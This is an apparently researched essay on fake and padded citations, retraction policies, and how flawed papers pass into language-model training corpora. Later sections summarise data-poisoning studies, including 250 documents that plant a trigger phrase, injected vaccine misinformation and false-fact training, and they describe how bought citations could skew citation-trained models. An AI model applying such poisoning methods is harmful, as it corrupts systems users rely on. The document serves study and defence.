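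EMNLP 2026 has one of the strictest rules. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, announced that it would check every reference in every submission and that senior committee members would review the ones it flagged. One unverifiable reference may be enough to reject a paper, and the conference may bar all of the paper's authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027.

"Unverifiable" is broader than "non-existent". İlter could neither confirm nor rule out four of 9,012 references, even after searching by hand. If such references were spread evenly, about two in every 100 papers with 50 references each would contain one. A fair version of the rule would let authors supply the cited work. Sakai and colleagues' tool, HalluCiteChecker, highlights doubtful entries, and they propose that authors submit evidence when the tool is wrong.

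arXiv punishes the author as well as rejecting the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output. His examples include hallucinated references, leftover comments from a chatbot, and tables that still contain made-up numbers. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them. Dietterich argued that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reported. He set out the policy in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page, according to Tay.

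Authors can appeal, which makes the ban fairer but also more work to run. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson points out that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year probably contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge every case and appeal. If arXiv punishes only a few cases, authors will have little reason to worry. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at mills.

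### Retractions and new journal rules

Some journals retract papers for false references even when nobody has questioned the findings. Besides the cases at *PNAS* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 李 and 梅 describe a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong that a Springer Nature journal retracted in December 2025, two months after publication. Its corresponding author asked for the retraction and gave up a post as associate dean at the University of Hong Kong. The British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers from its journals in May 2026, according to Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*

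Editors make the same mistake. The two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references named articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reported that Taylor & Francis asked them to explain, found that their answers did not resolve the problem, and retracted the editorial on 12 November 2026.

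A journal can retract a paper without telling the people whose names appear on the invented works it cited. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, suspects that most hallucinated citations go undiscovered.

The news article *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* (岳怀让, 2026) summarises rules on AI and references that several Chinese journals published in October 2026. The history journal *Shilin* bars authors from inventing sources and from using AI-generated references without verifying them. A preprint platform for music research bans made-up references, quotations and archival sources.

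The engineering journal *Science Technology and Engineering* goes further and defines four practices as serious misconduct:

- inventing works or their bibliographic details
- citing a real work for something it doesn't contain in order to support an argument
- listing large numbers of unread works to make the reference list longer
- presenting a second-hand citation as a direct one, or altering details such as the type of source

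These practices cover references that don't exist, don't support the claim they are cited for, or are padding, whereas the conference rules above deal only with works that nobody can find. If the paper has been published, the journal will issue a retraction notice and delete the online version. It will refuse submissions from all of the paper's authors for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases, and may inform their employers and funders. Deleting the paper seems a mistake, because readers who find citations to it may be unable to see what it said.

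The ban on citing unread works will also be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a reference list what its author has read. An editor can see when a text never mentions half of its references, and some bought citations have been found this way. Copying references without reading the works also seems to be common among honest authors. In Xu's survey, 17% of AI users admitted citing unread papers that a chatbot had suggested.

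### Honest mistakes and co-authors

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that a hallucinated reference deserves a speeding ticket, not the death penalty. He argues that errors get into economics papers as they pass back and forth among many co-authors, and that requiring every author to check every citation or risk a ban is unreasonable. He also thinks hallucinated references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real work for something that isn't in it is much worse.

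David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replies that references are easy to check, so authors who neglect them may be careless with their data too. He would retract such papers even if the error was unintentional, because readers can no longer trust them. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected fake references in education journals, considers a one-year ban lenient. He argues that a non-existent reference shows that the authors cited something they had not read.

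Miller is probably right that unsupporting references do more harm than hallucinated ones. They are far more common, and a reader who looks one up finds a real paper on roughly the right subject. But hallucinated references aren't always obvious, since many have passed peer review. Sanders's argument depends on a plausible link between careless references and careless data, but none of the large audits tested it. Most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two false references, which could easily come from a chatbot that reformatted a list. That explanation is less likely for a paper like the one in which 18 of 30 references were false. The British Educational Research Association makes a similar distinction. Its editors may ask for a correction or reject the paper, depending on how many errors there are and how serious they look.

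Collective punishment is harder to defend. It gives every co-author a reason to check the list, and nobody can escape by blaming a colleague. But it also punishes students who ran the experiments and never saw the references. Sholto David, who investigates image manipulation in papers, worries about unfairness to students, though he finds arXiv's policy reasonable at first glance. In Xu's survey, 92% of respondents said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, yet 41% admitted pasting in entries without checking them, so under a strict rule many of them would need luck to avoid punishment.

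Penalties for retractions can also discourage retractions. India's main research funder will require applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years, and institutions with many retractions will lose marks in the national university ranking. David fears that this will make universities less willing to correct their bad research. Achal Agrawal, who campaigned for the funder's rule, accepts that such penalties are sometimes unfair but thinks they are necessary while universities reward the number of publications.

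### Papers that nobody has corrected

When Topaz and colleagues completed their audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with false references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. About 45 papers had received a correction, a retraction or some other response.

This doesn't show that publishers refused to act, because many of the false references had probably gone unnoticed until the audit. The rate was also highest in the newest papers, which publishers had had little time to correct. A second count, some months after publishers had seen the list, would be a better test. Without such a list, publishers may receive few reports, since 44% of respondents in Xu's survey said they would ignore a suspicious reference or only check it privately.

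Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. They also want databases of research problems to add a separate category for fabricated references. Some publishers have started automatic checks before peer review. According to 李 and 梅, the *Science* journals use automated tools and say they have found no false references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for checking citations, while PLOS was still exploring its options.

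It is less clear what publishers should do with the papers they find. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz and colleagues recommend a correction or retraction where the false reference affects the paper's conclusions. The *Nature* analysis implies that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 alone contain an invalid reference. Retracting all of them would nearly triple the number of retractions in the Retraction Watch Database, which held about 66,000 in July 2026. For a paper with a single false reference, it would be more realistic to correct the entry and check the sentence that relies on it.

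## What happens to papers and references in training corpora

When a journal corrects or retracts a paper, it updates its own website, but language models train on plain-text copies collected earlier. These copies may lack both the false references and any notice about them. Commercial developers say little about how they prepare such copies. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that even the most powerful models with downloadable parameters come without their training data. peS2o, one scholarly corpus that outsiders can inspect, contains about 39 million papers and abstracts that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for training.

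### From PDF to plain text

peS2o comes from a larger collection, which Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *S2ORC*. They started from the records of Semantic Scholar, which gathers papers from publishers, from archives such as arXiv and PubMed, and from the open web. Where several copies of a paper existed, they chose one PDF, preferably from an open-access source. If a journal stamps "retracted" on its own PDF but the authors' preprint is free, this rule may select the unstamped preprint.

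Grobid then splits the PDF into paragraphs, in-text citations and reference entries. To find out which paper an entry refers to, another program cuts the titles into overlapping three-character sequences and compares them:

score = 2 × J × C ÷ (J + C)

J is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both titles. C is the number of shared sequences divided by the number in the shorter title. The program links the entry to the best match that scores above 0.8. Suppose two titles have 40 sequences each. If they share 32, the score is 0.73 and the program makes no link. If they share 35, the score is 0.82 and the program records a citation. Most invented references should therefore stay unlinked, but one whose title closely resembles a real title can be recorded as a citation of the real paper.

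The average open-access PDF had 27.6 reference entries, of which 19.3 were linked to works in the collection. The unlinked entries can't be counted as invented works, because many real works are missing from the collection.

S2ORC keeps all this information, but peS2o drops most of it. The table shows what happens to a paper at each step listed in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023).

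| Step | Reference list | In-text citation | Retraction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Kept | Kept if the full text is free | A separate document, if collected at all |
| Conversion | Split into entries | Kept in its paragraph | A stamp on the PDF may survive as text |
| Removal of parts | Deleted | Apparently kept | No data field records a retraction |
| Filtering | Already gone | Kept if the paper passes | Usually too short to pass |

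The last cell is an inference from the length rules. A full text needs a title, an abstract, at least 500 words and at least five paragraphs. If a document has only a title and abstract, the abstract must be 50 to 1,000 words long. A typical retraction notice is a paragraph or two with no abstract, so it probably fails both tests. Other corpora have similar rules. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus that excludes text files under 8 kilobytes, roughly 1,300 words. These rules are meant to remove scraps and failed conversions, but they also remove notices.

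None of the peS2o filters checks whether a paper is reliable. One comes close to detecting bad writing by deleting sections whose words are extremely rare on average (an average log probability below −20, or about two in a billion if the logarithms are natural). This removes text garbled by a scanner, but it misses phrases such as "arbitrary timberland", a botched paraphrase of "random forest", because the filter scores each word separately and both words are ordinary English.

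Deduplication can also remove a retraction notice. If a corpus contains both the original article and a copy marked as retracted, a program that removes near-identical texts will usually keep only one, without favoring the marked copy.

### What is left of a padded list

peS2o would keep the whole paragraph from the invented paper on nurses' sleep but drop the reference list. A model would still train on the false statement about Tilby's findings and the description of a trial by Okonjo and Feld that never took place, but not on the titles and journals that a reader could use to check these claims. If the paper used numbered references, the text would contain markers such as "[14]" with no matching entry.

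Removing reference lists affects padded references most, because many of them appear only in the list, as in the papers that Ibrahim and colleagues obtained from a citation seller. Those references would be missing from the training data of a model trained on peS2o. If a padded reference has its own sentence in the text, as Marrow's study of cement does, that sentence would remain.

Most papers in peS2o contribute no citations, because nearly four in five documents are only a title and an abstract, and abstracts rarely cite anything. These documents contain only 14% of the corpus's words, however.

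Some developers delete the in-text citations too. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, describe preparing 1.8 million arXiv papers this way. They wanted to avoid pointing the model to material it would not receive. But deleting the citation turns "Amber glasses remove the delay entirely (Prewitt, 2010)" into "Amber glasses remove the delay entirely", which nobody can trace to a retracted paper.

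Other recent projects also leave out reference lists. *SciTBERT* (2026) uses only the body text from a March 2026 copy of S2ORC, along with abstracts. *Less is More* (2026), about models that summarise papers, uses section tags to find and remove references and acknowledgements in PubMed Central articles.

Cleaning can also remove signs of carelessness. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) instructs a language model to delete placeholders such as "[Insert citation here]" from academic texts. Such a placeholder is a good reason to distrust a paper, but the cleaned text shows no trace of it. The *daVinci-LLM* project goes further and has a large language model rewrite the papers. This could alter citations, as can happen when authors polish their text with a chatbot.

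### Retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched the Allen Institute's peS2o corpus for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The corpus includes papers up to 3 January 2023, so the retractions happened before it was compiled.

The search compared titles and years and found 12,651 matches. In a first check, only 25 of 30 matches were correct, below the standard Gracia had set in advance. In a second check, 145 of 150 were correct, which gives an estimate of 12,229 retracted papers (95% interval 11,694–12,470), about a third of those searched. In health and biology the share was 48%, perhaps because PubMed makes so many abstracts available.

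For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%), the corpus contained no mention of the retraction. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a search by title could miss papers whose publishers had added "Retracted" to the title. A single AI model, Claude, made these readings, and no person reviewed them. Gracia also cofounded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. Still, one would expect this result from a corpus that has no data field for retractions and filters out short notices.

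Retraction notices listed a paper mill or manipulated peer review as a reason for 22% of the raw matches, or about 2,800 papers. Errors or unreliable results were the most common reason (27%), and fabricated or falsified data accounted for 7%.

Retracted papers make up only about 3 in 10,000 documents in peS2o. Unretracted papers from paper mills are probably a much larger problem. If 1% of the corpus came from mills, which is below most estimates for biomedicine, it would contain about 390,000 mill papers, 140 times the number of retracted ones.

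Gracia also wanted to count the papers in peS2o that cite a paper after its retraction, but could not because only 3 of the 3,001 papers checked had a references section. Many of the 3,001 may have been abstracts, which never have one. But even if only a fifth were full texts, about 0.5% of those would have one.

Gracia counted the citations in OpenAlex instead. Of 397 retracted papers, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. They had 2,210 such citations in total, 637 of them to a single paper. An attempt to find out how the citing papers used the retracted work failed its check, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the program. In the 24 confirmed cases, none of the citing papers mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. Deleting a retracted paper from a corpus would therefore leave some of its findings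 in papers that journals have no other reason to retract.

### Papers on the web

Scholarly collections are only one source of training text. In Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus that includes peS2o, papers supply 2.3% of the tokens and web pages 81%. The web pages include journal articles, repositories and researchers' own sites, and reference lists on these pages go through different filters from those in scholarly collections.

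Soldaini and colleagues remove web paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, a rule that affected 23% of the characters. Many sites put each reference in its own paragraph, so the rule keeps an entry that ends with "pp. 12–19." but removes one that ends with a DOI and no full stop. A journal's house style can therefore affect whether a reference reaches the model.

Another step in preparing the web part of Dolma deletes exact copies of paragraphs. If 16 papers list the same invented work in exactly the same form, about one copy should remain. If they format it differently, all 16 may remain. Deleting copies probably makes invented references less prominent in training text than in the literature, though nobody seems to have counted how many reference lists survive in a web crawl.

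Language models can write well-formed references, so their training data must include many reference lists. Academic PDFs may be one source. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open corpus whose main training mix includes 805 billion tokens from academic PDFs, 13.6% of the total. A program converts the PDFs into running text, and reference lists would remain in that text unless a later step removed them.

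Web copies also outlast corrections. Gracia searched samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large web corpora, for uncorrected versions of official texts that their publishers had since corrected. The samples still contained at least 124 of 1,764 errors in European Union laws, and 91% of the errors found were on sites that the EU doesn't run. Gracia did not search for retracted papers, but authors and repositories also keep copies of papers, which journals can't change.

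### Galactica and marked citations

Some developers have kept citations on purpose. Meta AI trained Galactica, an early language model for science, on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers and abstracts (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). At each in-text citation, the developers inserted the cited paper's title and first author between two special markers. Given a sentence and the opening marker, the model could then suggest a reference.

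To test this, the team asked a version with 6.7 billion parameters for the papers that had introduced 1,705 machine learning methods. Its accuracy depended strongly on how often the corpus mentioned each paper:

| Mentions in the corpus | Correct | Wrong paper | Invented title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 50–99 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

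The team also replaced titles with arbitrary codes. For papers mentioned once, the model then invented only 3.5% of its answers but got only 1.8% right. Titles gave it more chances both to be right and to invent something plausible.

These results suggest that padded references could affect a model of this kind. Buying 50 citations might move a paper from the first row of the table to the third, making the model more likely to recall its title correctly. But much-cited papers also differ from obscure ones in other ways, so the extra citations alone might not have this effect. The sellers would also have to cite the paper in the text, because Galactica's markers were placed at in-text citations. The smaller versions recommended popular papers too often, and some of that bias remained in the largest.

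The Galactica corpus ends in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it can contain few references invented by chatbots. A similar corpus collected today would contain more, marked in the same way as real references.

### Citations as evidence that papers are related

Some models are trained on the citation links between papers but not on the text of the reference lists. One such model, SPECTER (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a search engine can use to recommend similar papers.

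SPECTER starts from the language model SciBERT and trains on sets of three papers: a query paper, a paper that it cites, and a paper that it does not cite. For each set, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = max(d(query, cited) − d(query, uncited) + 1, 0)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The loss is zero when the cited paper is at least 1 closer to the query than the uncited one. For each query, the developers used up to five sets. In three of them, the uncited paper was chosen at random. In the other two, it was harder to distinguish because one of the query's references cited it.

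Suppose the paper on nurses' sleep is the query. The distances in this example are invented.

| Cited paper | Distance | Uncited paper | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilby on light and sleep in teenagers | 2 | A random study of bridge corrosion | 9 | 0 |
| Marrow on cement deliveries | 9 | A melatonin study that Tilby cites | 3 | 7 |

Training on the first row doesn't change the model, because the model already puts the papers in the right order. Training on the second row makes the model worse, because the padded reference acts as a wrong label and moves the cement study closer to the nursing paper and the melatonin study further away.

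Tilby's paper is still a correct label because it is about light and sleep, even though it does not support the sentence that cites it. A non-existent reference usually supplies no label, because it has no abstract to compare, unless a program has mistakenly linked it to a real paper. Sneaked references could become labels for a model trained on links from Crossref or OpenAlex.

A single padded reference should do very little harm. SPECTER was trained on about 684,000 sets of three papers, and one bad entry in a list of 45 references has about an 11% chance of being among the five cited papers drawn. The greater risk comes from a citation seller who adds the same works to many papers on one subject, because those citations all reinforce the same error. If a publisher then used the model to score the relevance of references, the planted works would score higher than they deserve.

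Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The experiment would take fairly little computing, since SPECTER needed only a few days on one graphics processor. Researchers could replace 1%, 5% or 10% of the cited papers with irrelevant ones, retrain the model, and measure how much its recommendations worsen. Developers can avoid the problem by using labels other than citations. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) trains a model on pairs of sections from the same paper, so padded reference lists don't affect how the pairs are chosen.

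### Filters for withdrawn and poor papers

The most direct filter removes withdrawn papers. Gupta (2026), who trained a small model on arXiv's source files, excluded submissions whose comments said they had been withdrawn. This filter misses many bad papers, because a journal's retraction does not automatically withdraw the preprint.

Gracia suggests adding a field to each document that points to its retraction notice, which Crossref already makes available. Developers could then drop the paper or attach a warning. Dropping every retracted paper would remove about 0.03% of the documents in peS2o, so there is little reason not to do it. The value of a warning is less certain. In Gracia's tests on corrected laws, labels in the prompts helped the larger models, but nobody tested labels in training data.

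Developers can also use language models to score the papers. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance used a small model to remove clearly defective papers and a stronger one to select the best for a later stage of training. The *daVinci-LLM* pipeline uses a small classifier to rate educational value and discards documents with none. Such filters probably catch broken text and empty papers. But a mill paper built from a template can be clear and well organised, and a model can't determine from the text alone whether anyone did the experiment. The ByteDance experiments don't show how much the filter helps, because the models they compared trained on the same selected papers.

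### Selecting papers by journal impact

Another approach is to prefer papers from highly cited journals. Galactica's developers left out papers from journals with low impact factors when they used Semantic Scholar's full texts, but did not report testing this rule separately.

Laï-king and Paroubek (2024) tested the idea in *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*. They scored PubMed abstracts by their journal's h-index or SCImago Journal Rank (SJR), which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. They then continued training BERT on the top or middle of each ranking, or on a random selection. Every model trained for 3,598 steps, so models with fewer abstracts went through them more times. The table gives average scores on 11 biomedical tasks, such as recognising disease names and answering questions.

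| Abstracts used | 25% of the corpus | 50% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Highest h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Middle h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Highest SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |
| Middle SJR | 78.41 | Not tested |

BERT scored 75.89 without the additional training, so the abstracts helped, but the choice of abstracts made practically no difference. The best selection beat the matching random one by 0.09 points.

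This is good evidence against using journal impact as a general filter for abstracts. It is weaker evidence about false findings, because most of the tasks test whether a model can process biomedical language. A model may learn the name of a disease as well from an abstract with invented results as from an honest one. The experiment also included no full papers and no group trained only on the lowest-ranked journals. Newer projects mostly use scores based on the text itself, and none of those described here repeats the comparison with full papers.

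Bought citations could make a filter based on impact factor do more harm than good. Suppose a developer admits only journals with an impact factor of at least 2.2. If 100 extra citations raised the impact factor of a journal with 200 recent articles from 2 to 2.5, all 200 would enter the corpus. If the journal could buy those citations for $500, the price asked by the seller in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, it would pay $2.50 per article admitted.

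High impact doesn't guarantee that papers are sound, even when nobody has bought citations, since Scancar and colleagues' model also flagged many cancer papers in leading journals. A threshold based on each paper's own citations would be even easier to evade. If it were set at ten, a paper mill could get a paper into the corpus by buying the smallest package that Eggleton describes. The threshold would also exclude sound papers that nobody had cited yet.

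## Whether flawed papers make language models worse

Many flawed papers end up in training corpora, but one document among billions often has no detectable effect on a model's answers. If such papers do make models worse, a model might learn a false phrase or claim, learn and repeat invented references, or become less able in general. Experiments have shown that false text can change a model's answers on a particular subject, but it is much less certain that the flawed papers now in training corpora have done so. The best-documented case began with a bad scan of two sound papers.

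### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022 a Russian chemist, writing on PubPeer under the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus, questioned a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, but vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers who first listed tortured phrases, found the term in several other papers, most with authors in Iran. The ibuprofen paper also matched a Farsi advertisement offering authorship on Telegram. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024.

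Magazinov suspected that a scanning error produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In a 1959 article printed in two columns, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and a program that reads straight across the page joins them. Magazinov speculated that a language model might have learned the phrase from such a scan and produced text that the same network of fraudsters then copied.

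*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also identifies another likely origin, a translation slip from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two papers from 2017 and 2019 use the phrase in English captions and abstracts. Both came out before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so a translation slip explains them much better than a language model does. The publisher MDPI later corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy", which also fits a translation slip.

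The three researchers, at Queensland University of Technology, then gave language models passages from the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. In one version of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely alternative.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase in training, but weaker evidence of where the phrase came from. Snoswell and colleagues name Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source. They inferred this from what developers have said about their training data, which was possible only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. GPT-3 also trained on books and Wikipedia. It was over 100 times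 the size of GPT-2, so it may simply have memorised something that a smaller model could not.

The tests don't show that a language model put the phrase into any published paper. A model that completes a 1950s passage with the misread text has memorized the passage, but it may never use the phrase when someone asks it to describe how they examined a sample. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase in April 2025. The phrase could have come from a chatbot, a faulty translation or an earlier paper. Freethink reported that the Queensland team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, but the team confirmed only the part about what models had learned.

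Publishers disagreed about what to do. Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper's use of the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

The phrase itself probably does little harm, since anyone who knows electron microscopy can see that it is wrong. Its rarity makes it useful to researchers, who could look for it in one model after another. A false claim in ordinary words is much harder to trace, and this method can find only errors that somebody already knows about.

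### How much false text changes an answer

Researchers can measure the effect of false text directly by adding a known amount to the training data. The table shows the amounts added and the results in three sets of experiments.

| Study | Dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues (2025) | 0.001% of tokens, about 2,000 articles | 4.8% more harmful medical content |
| Souly and colleagues (2025) | 100 documents | No reliable effect |
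| Souly and colleagues (2025) | 250 documents, 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model | Gibberish after a set phrase |
| Tian and Rizoiu (2026) | 1,000 false statements per fact | False answer preferred in 95.8–100% of direct tests |
| Tian and Rizoiu (2026) | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | False claim in 15 of 36 answers |

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The resulting 4.8% increase in harmful answers was small in absolute terms. If the increase is relative, a model that had given harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 questions would now give about 105. That is still a large effect for one part in 100,000 of the training text. The team also built a program that checks a model's output against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of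 the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, but that figure means little without a false positive rate.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that larger models need more poisoned documents because they train on more clean text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the poisoning's effect.

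The 250 planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a phrase that ordinary text does not contain, so nothing in the clean data contradicted them. Accurate text about a well-known drug would contradict a false claim about it, so the result does not show that 250 bad papers can change what a model says about a drug. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, also cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

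A few documents might be enough to mislead a model about a subject that nothing else covers. The invented disease bixonimania looks like such a case, although chatbots could have found it by searching the web rather than learning about it in training.

Most of these experiments test only a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested decisions that depend on those answers. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then had each model play a guessing game. The board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among a given four. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of true statements.

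After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, the models nearly always preferred the false capital when tested directly. In the game, however, they picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. The share of correct picks fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead to a third city.

The smallest model also made wrong decisions in games that relied on facts it still answered correctly. After 500 false statements per fact, it still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Testing a model only by asking it for facts would miss this damage.

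The other experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, and repeated each kind of training three times. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

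In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with three answers after training on the corrected versions and one after training on unrelated text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The number of false answers varied between training runs, from two to eight out of 12. Models sometimes failed to reproduce the number 183 but still claimed there had been arrests. Similarly, a model trained on a fraudulent paper might repeat its conclusion even when it can no longer reproduce the data.

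### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The doses in these experiments can be compared with what is in a real corpus. Gracia's estimate of 12,229 retracted papers is about 0.03% of the 39 million documents in peS2o. Papers supply 2.3% of the tokens in Dolma, the larger corpus that includes peS2o. If retracted papers are of average length, their share of Dolma is:

0.03% × 2.3% ≈ 0.0007%

That is close to the 0.001% of tokens that Alber and colleagues used to make a model more harmful. If 1% of the papers came from paper mills, those papers would supply about 0.02% of the tokens, about 20 times the share Alber and colleagues used.

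The comparison probably overstates the danger of real corpora. The planted articles all spread misinformation about one subject, whereas retracted papers cover thousands of subjects and most of their sentences are ordinary background. Many contain no false findings. Retraction notices listed plagiarism for 11% of the papers that Gracia matched and duplicate publication for 10%, and neither makes a result wrong.

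Errors in different directions may also partly cancel out. Suppose 20 honest papers find that amber glasses shorten the delay in nurses' sleep by 10 minutes, and 20 fraudulent papers each report a different invented number. Each false number appears only once, so 10 minutes remains by far the most common answer. If the 20 fraudulent papers all report 90 minutes instead, the two answers are equally common.

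Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do more than count. Small models trained on thousands of mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong solutions that the error program could have written:

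share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Wrong solutions | Model with 86 million parameters | Five models with 418 million to 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

The models modestly preferred the correct solution to random errors, but not to a consistent false rule. With random errors, the preference persisted even when each correct solution had four wrong ones beside it. Its share was then 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. With a consistent false rule, the preference followed frequency. The model preferred the false system in 72% of comparisons when that system supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

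Models that write arithmetic differ greatly from models that summarise medical texts, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference in this test. One consistent rule, which made only the first multiplication in each problem wrong, did slightly worse than the correct solution, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

If the pattern does hold for papers, the number of flawed papers in a corpus matters less than how far they agree. Most retracted papers attract little later support. In Gracia's sample, the median retracted paper had one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction, but one had 637. A famous fraudulent finding that hundreds of authors have repeated is more worrying than hundreds of unrelated bad papers. Paper mills may fall between these two cases. Their templates give thousands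 of papers the same structure, in which some gene promotes some cancer, so a model might learn to predict such a result even if it can't reproduce any of the individual claims.

### What models know about retractions

A false finding would do less harm if models also learned that a journal had retracted it. Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, has twice tested whether they do.

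In the earlier study, Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or seriously disputed papers and asked it to rate the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and most of the ratings were high. According to Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, the team also asked ChatGPT directly whether claims from retracted papers were true. Almost two-thirds of its answers described the claims as true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% called them false.

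A retraction doesn't always mean that a claim is false, and the figures Khedkar gives include no comparison with claims from sound papers. They show that ChatGPT did not warn users, but not how often it misled them.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Thelwall asked three models that could not search the web whether each of 161 papers had been retracted. All the papers had attracted wide attention, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%). Each model denied that the other papers had been retracted.

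All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas random guessing would have produced agreement on fewer than one. So some retraction notices, or news about them, affected what the models learned. But the models' explanations were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data, which the official notice did not mention.

The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often replied that the text did not mention a retraction. They might have answered correctly more often if they had been told they could also use information from their training data. However, these retractions were famous, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

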